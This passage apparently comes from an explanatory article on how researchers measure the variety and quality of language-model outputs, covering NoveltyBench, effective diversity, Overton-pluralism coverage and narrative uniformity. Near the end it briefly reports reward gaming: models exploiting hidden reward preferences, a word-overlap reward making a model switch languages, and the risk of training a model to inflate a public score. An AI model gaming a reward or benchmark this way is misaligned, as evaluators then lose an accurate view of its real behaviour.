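On the remaining 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to an appendix. Such errors raise low scores and lower high ones. If the classifier made mistakes at random in 20% of comparisons, a model that repeated one idea ten times would average about 2.0 instead of 1, and a model with ten different ideas would average about 5.5 instead of 10. Real errors probably occur mostly on borderline pairs, which would reduce the distortion. Even so, the scores are more useful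 for ranking models than for counting their ideas.

A second score, utility, takes quality into account. It assumes a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, has a probability p of asking for another:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · new(i) · u(i)

Here k is the number of answers and u(i) is the quality of answer i, which a reward model rates from 1 to 10. The term new(i) is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set p to 0.8. A model then scores 1.8 if it gives the same answer ten times with a quality of 8, and 8 if it gives ten different answers of that quality. At p = 0 only the first answer counts, so the benchmark becomes an ordinary per-response metric.

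Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested 20 models, including these seven:

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models tended to give more varied answers. The smallest Llama gave the most distinct answers but had low utility, so many of those answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence for the pattern because it had the highest utility of all 20 models. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which gave slightly more distinct answers than GPT-4o mini. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, also found that larger models lose more of their variety in meaning after instruction tuning.

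For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts. When asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, they gave seven different names. Four of the five GPT-4o replies printed in the paper named Maryam Mirzakhani. Overall, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave less varied answers than this small group from a single institution. But when the researchers kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the group. This helps one person who wants more ideas, but it doesn't add variety when thirty students each ask once.

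Later runs have often used older or smaller models. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench* reports that a December 2025 rerun of GPT-4o mini produced 2.62 distinct answers, close to the original 2.65. The utility score was 3.55, compared with 3.11 originally, probably because the rerun used a smaller model to rate quality. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) raised GPT-4o mini's distinct score by 28% by adding different material to the prompt.

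### When only good answers count

Random text would get a high distinct score. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only answers that meet a standard of quality:

effective diversity = number of different valid answers / number of answers

They applied this to 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described a function's input but not what the function should do, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on all of those inputs, so the method needs no AI judge.

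The preference-tuned models were much less varied than their base models when measured by embedding distance, which ignores quality. But they scored 1.29 standard deviations higher than the base models on effective diversity, and 0.77 higher than models that had received only instruction tuning.

Much of a base model's apparent variety can consist of failures that nobody wants, which seriously challenges the claim that tuning collapses diversity. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. Only 8 of the base model's programs work, and each does something different. The tuned model produces 28 working programs that do 14 different things between them. The tuned model repeats itself more, but its user gets 14 distinct useful programs instead of 8. Researchers who compare raw variety before and after training could report a collapse even though users have more good options.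 The argument is weaker when a model keeps writing stories about lighthouses, because a story about something else could be just as good.

It also doesn't show how varied the good answers are. Among valid programs, Shypula and colleagues found that the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the instruction-tuned ones, by 1.31 standard deviations. The preference-tuned models led overall because they wrote more valid programs. Someone who can discard failures automatically could get part of that benefit by taking more samples from a more varied model. The standard for validity was also low, since a program could meet it without doing anything useful.

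The evidence is weaker for creative writing. An AI judge rated the quality of responses to 100 story prompts and the similarity of pairs of responses. The researchers multiplied each pair's difference by the quality ratings of both responses. The table shows the scores from their appendix, averaged over three styles of prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100. Tulu is a family of assistants built on Meta's Llama models.

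| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Variety, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning only | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| Tulu, preference tuning added | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Tulu, reinforcement learning added | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |
| Meta's own assistant | 29 | 51 | 4.0 |

All three Tulu versions had about twice the base model's weighted variety, including the one with only instruction tuning. The paper reports a significant further gain from preference tuning in its summary statistics, but the individual scores in the appendix don't show it. Meta's own assistants scored below their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons, so preference tuning doesn't reliably increase effective diversity in stories.

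Karouzos and colleagues separated the useful filtering of mistakes from real narrowing on tasks with checkable answers. They measured how much embedding distance fell from the base model to the tuned models, first for all answers and then for correct answers only. A drop that persists among correct answers can't be due to the removal of mistakes. The share of the drop that persisted depended on the task. It was 83% for format instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming test and under 10% for another.

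Stories have no correct answers, so this check doesn't work for them. On story prompts, the effective number of different responses among 16 samples fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the tuned models. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time, so a developer who looked only at win rates would see a large improvement and miss the drop in diversity.

### Several views in one answer

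Training can also move variety from separate answers into a single one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of the apparent loss of variety in open-ended question answering to tuned models giving fewer irrelevant or unhelpful answers and writing longer answers that combine what a base model would have spread over several samples.

Overton pluralism, the aim of presenting all reasonable answers, therefore needs its own measure. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Suppose a question has six such answers:

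| Model | Views in each reply | Distinct replies in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same summary of all six views every time | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Gives one view at random each time | 1 of 6 | About 5 |

The first model is ideal by the Overton standard, and the second does better on a count of distinct answers.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well model replies cover different viewpoints, using 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Each participant wrote their own view on each of three questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented it. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers treated people who voted alike as holders of one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if its holders rate the reply at least 4 on average.

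coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. A reply that represented only the supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and one group with a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, if each viewpoint counted equally. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants would raise the score to 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39. A model that satisfied exactly one group per question would score 0.17, and the pooled replies of all eight models would score 0.69. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by size, the average was 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 a model would score by satisfying only the largest group each time. Models that give everyone similar answers are therefore not compensating by summarizing all the viewpoints. The scores may understate what the replies contain, because people can give a reply a low rating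 when they dislike how it words their view.

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on 15 of the questions, so that developers could test new models without a new survey. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores, but they replaced the human ratings for one model at a time and kept those for the other seven. Comparing all eight predicted scores with the human scores gives a rank correlation of about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh in the human scores and first in the predicted scores. The models' scores were close together, so small errors could reorder them, but a developer still couldn't rely on Gemini's predictions to choose between similar models.

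Coverage alone also rewards padding. Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing it with validity, the share of a reply's views that also appear in the human reference set. If that set has six views, a reply that gives all six and adds six invented ones has 100% coverage but 50% validity.

Results also depend on the judge's instructions. In the OP-Bench benchmark, the judge decides whether a user would feel that a whole reply represents their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the criterion to whether the reply contains at least one clear view that matches the user's. The change is sensible for replies with several views, but the new scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

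Coverage can also depend on the user's prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's real responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, so a model that summarises a debate fairly for a neutral user may not do so for a partisan one.

### Patterns that a count can miss

A count of distinct answers reflects only the differences that its grouping rule detects. NoveltyBench might count ten stories with different plots as ten distinct answers, even if they all open with the weather and end with a reconciliation.

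Early evidence suggests that methods that look successful on word or embedding measures may leave other kinds of repetition in place. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tracked how stories opened and how their emotions rose and fell. Both became more uniform, even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the models exploited preferences hidden in the reward, which training then amplified.

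*Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes the related criticism that word and embedding measures don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. It proposes separate measures of theme, emotion and style. But stories have many properties, and some will look uniform after any kind of training. People's stories share patterns too, so uniform openings are evidence of collapse only if human writers vary theirs more.

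*Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* uses a sample of people's responses to estimate the range of legitimate answers, then checks which parts of that range a model's outputs reach. The evaluator doesn't have to choose groups or opinions in advance, but does have to collect human responses, which most diversity benchmarks don't require.

*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* scores an answer by the harmonic mean of its quality and its originality, which is the share of its word sequences that don't appear in the model's training data. An originality of 0.8 and a quality of 0.2 give 0.32, compared with an average of 0.5, so originality can't make up for poor quality. The score doesn't measure variety, so a model that gave everyone the same original, high-quality story would still score well.

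### Who uses these measures

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues examined 67 benchmark papers from two conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that over 90% evaluated models on a single or best answer. Some work on training methods has since used NoveltyBench, including *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), Darling and *Forty Shades of Blue*. The UK government's public collection of tests, Inspect Evals, also includes it, so other evaluators can run it without writing their own software.

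Leaderboards have been slower to change. In August 2025, the leaderboard on NoveltyBench's website still listed only the original 20 models, all dated 27 March. Arena's voters compare one answer from each model, and Artificial Analysis measures correctness and reliability over repeated attempts. Outside researchers test current models for related qualities. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of structural novelty, includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It is unclear how often developers measure variety before releasing a model, because they don't have to publish their internal tests.

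The cost of repeated sampling is one obstacle, but a modest one for short answers. NoveltyBench needs ten answers per prompt, or 11,000 instead of 1,100, plus at most 45 comparisons per prompt to group them. Epoch AI already runs GPQA Diamond more than ten times for most models. Repeated sampling is harder to afford when testing agents that work for hours on each task.

Dependence on a judge is a bigger problem. In the rerun of GPT-4o mini, utility rose by 0.44, while the original gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o was only 0.16. Two evaluators who used different models to judge quality could therefore disagree about which of the tested models is better. A fixed judge would make scores comparable, but its errors would also be fixed, and developers could learn to exploit them.

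A public diversity score is also easy to inflate. A developer could train a model to vary its answers only on the published prompts, or to pick from a long list of unusual topics. Training directly on a score can have stranger effects. In Darling, a word-overlap reward led a model to switch languages. Private prompts and regular human checks would make both problems easier to catch, but they would cost more.

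Developers may also hesitate to publish a score that penalizes deliberate consistency. When asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five replies printed in the NoveltyBench paper, while the eight researchers each named a different car. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent recommendation may be desirable here, and that their benchmark doesn't measure how much variety users want.
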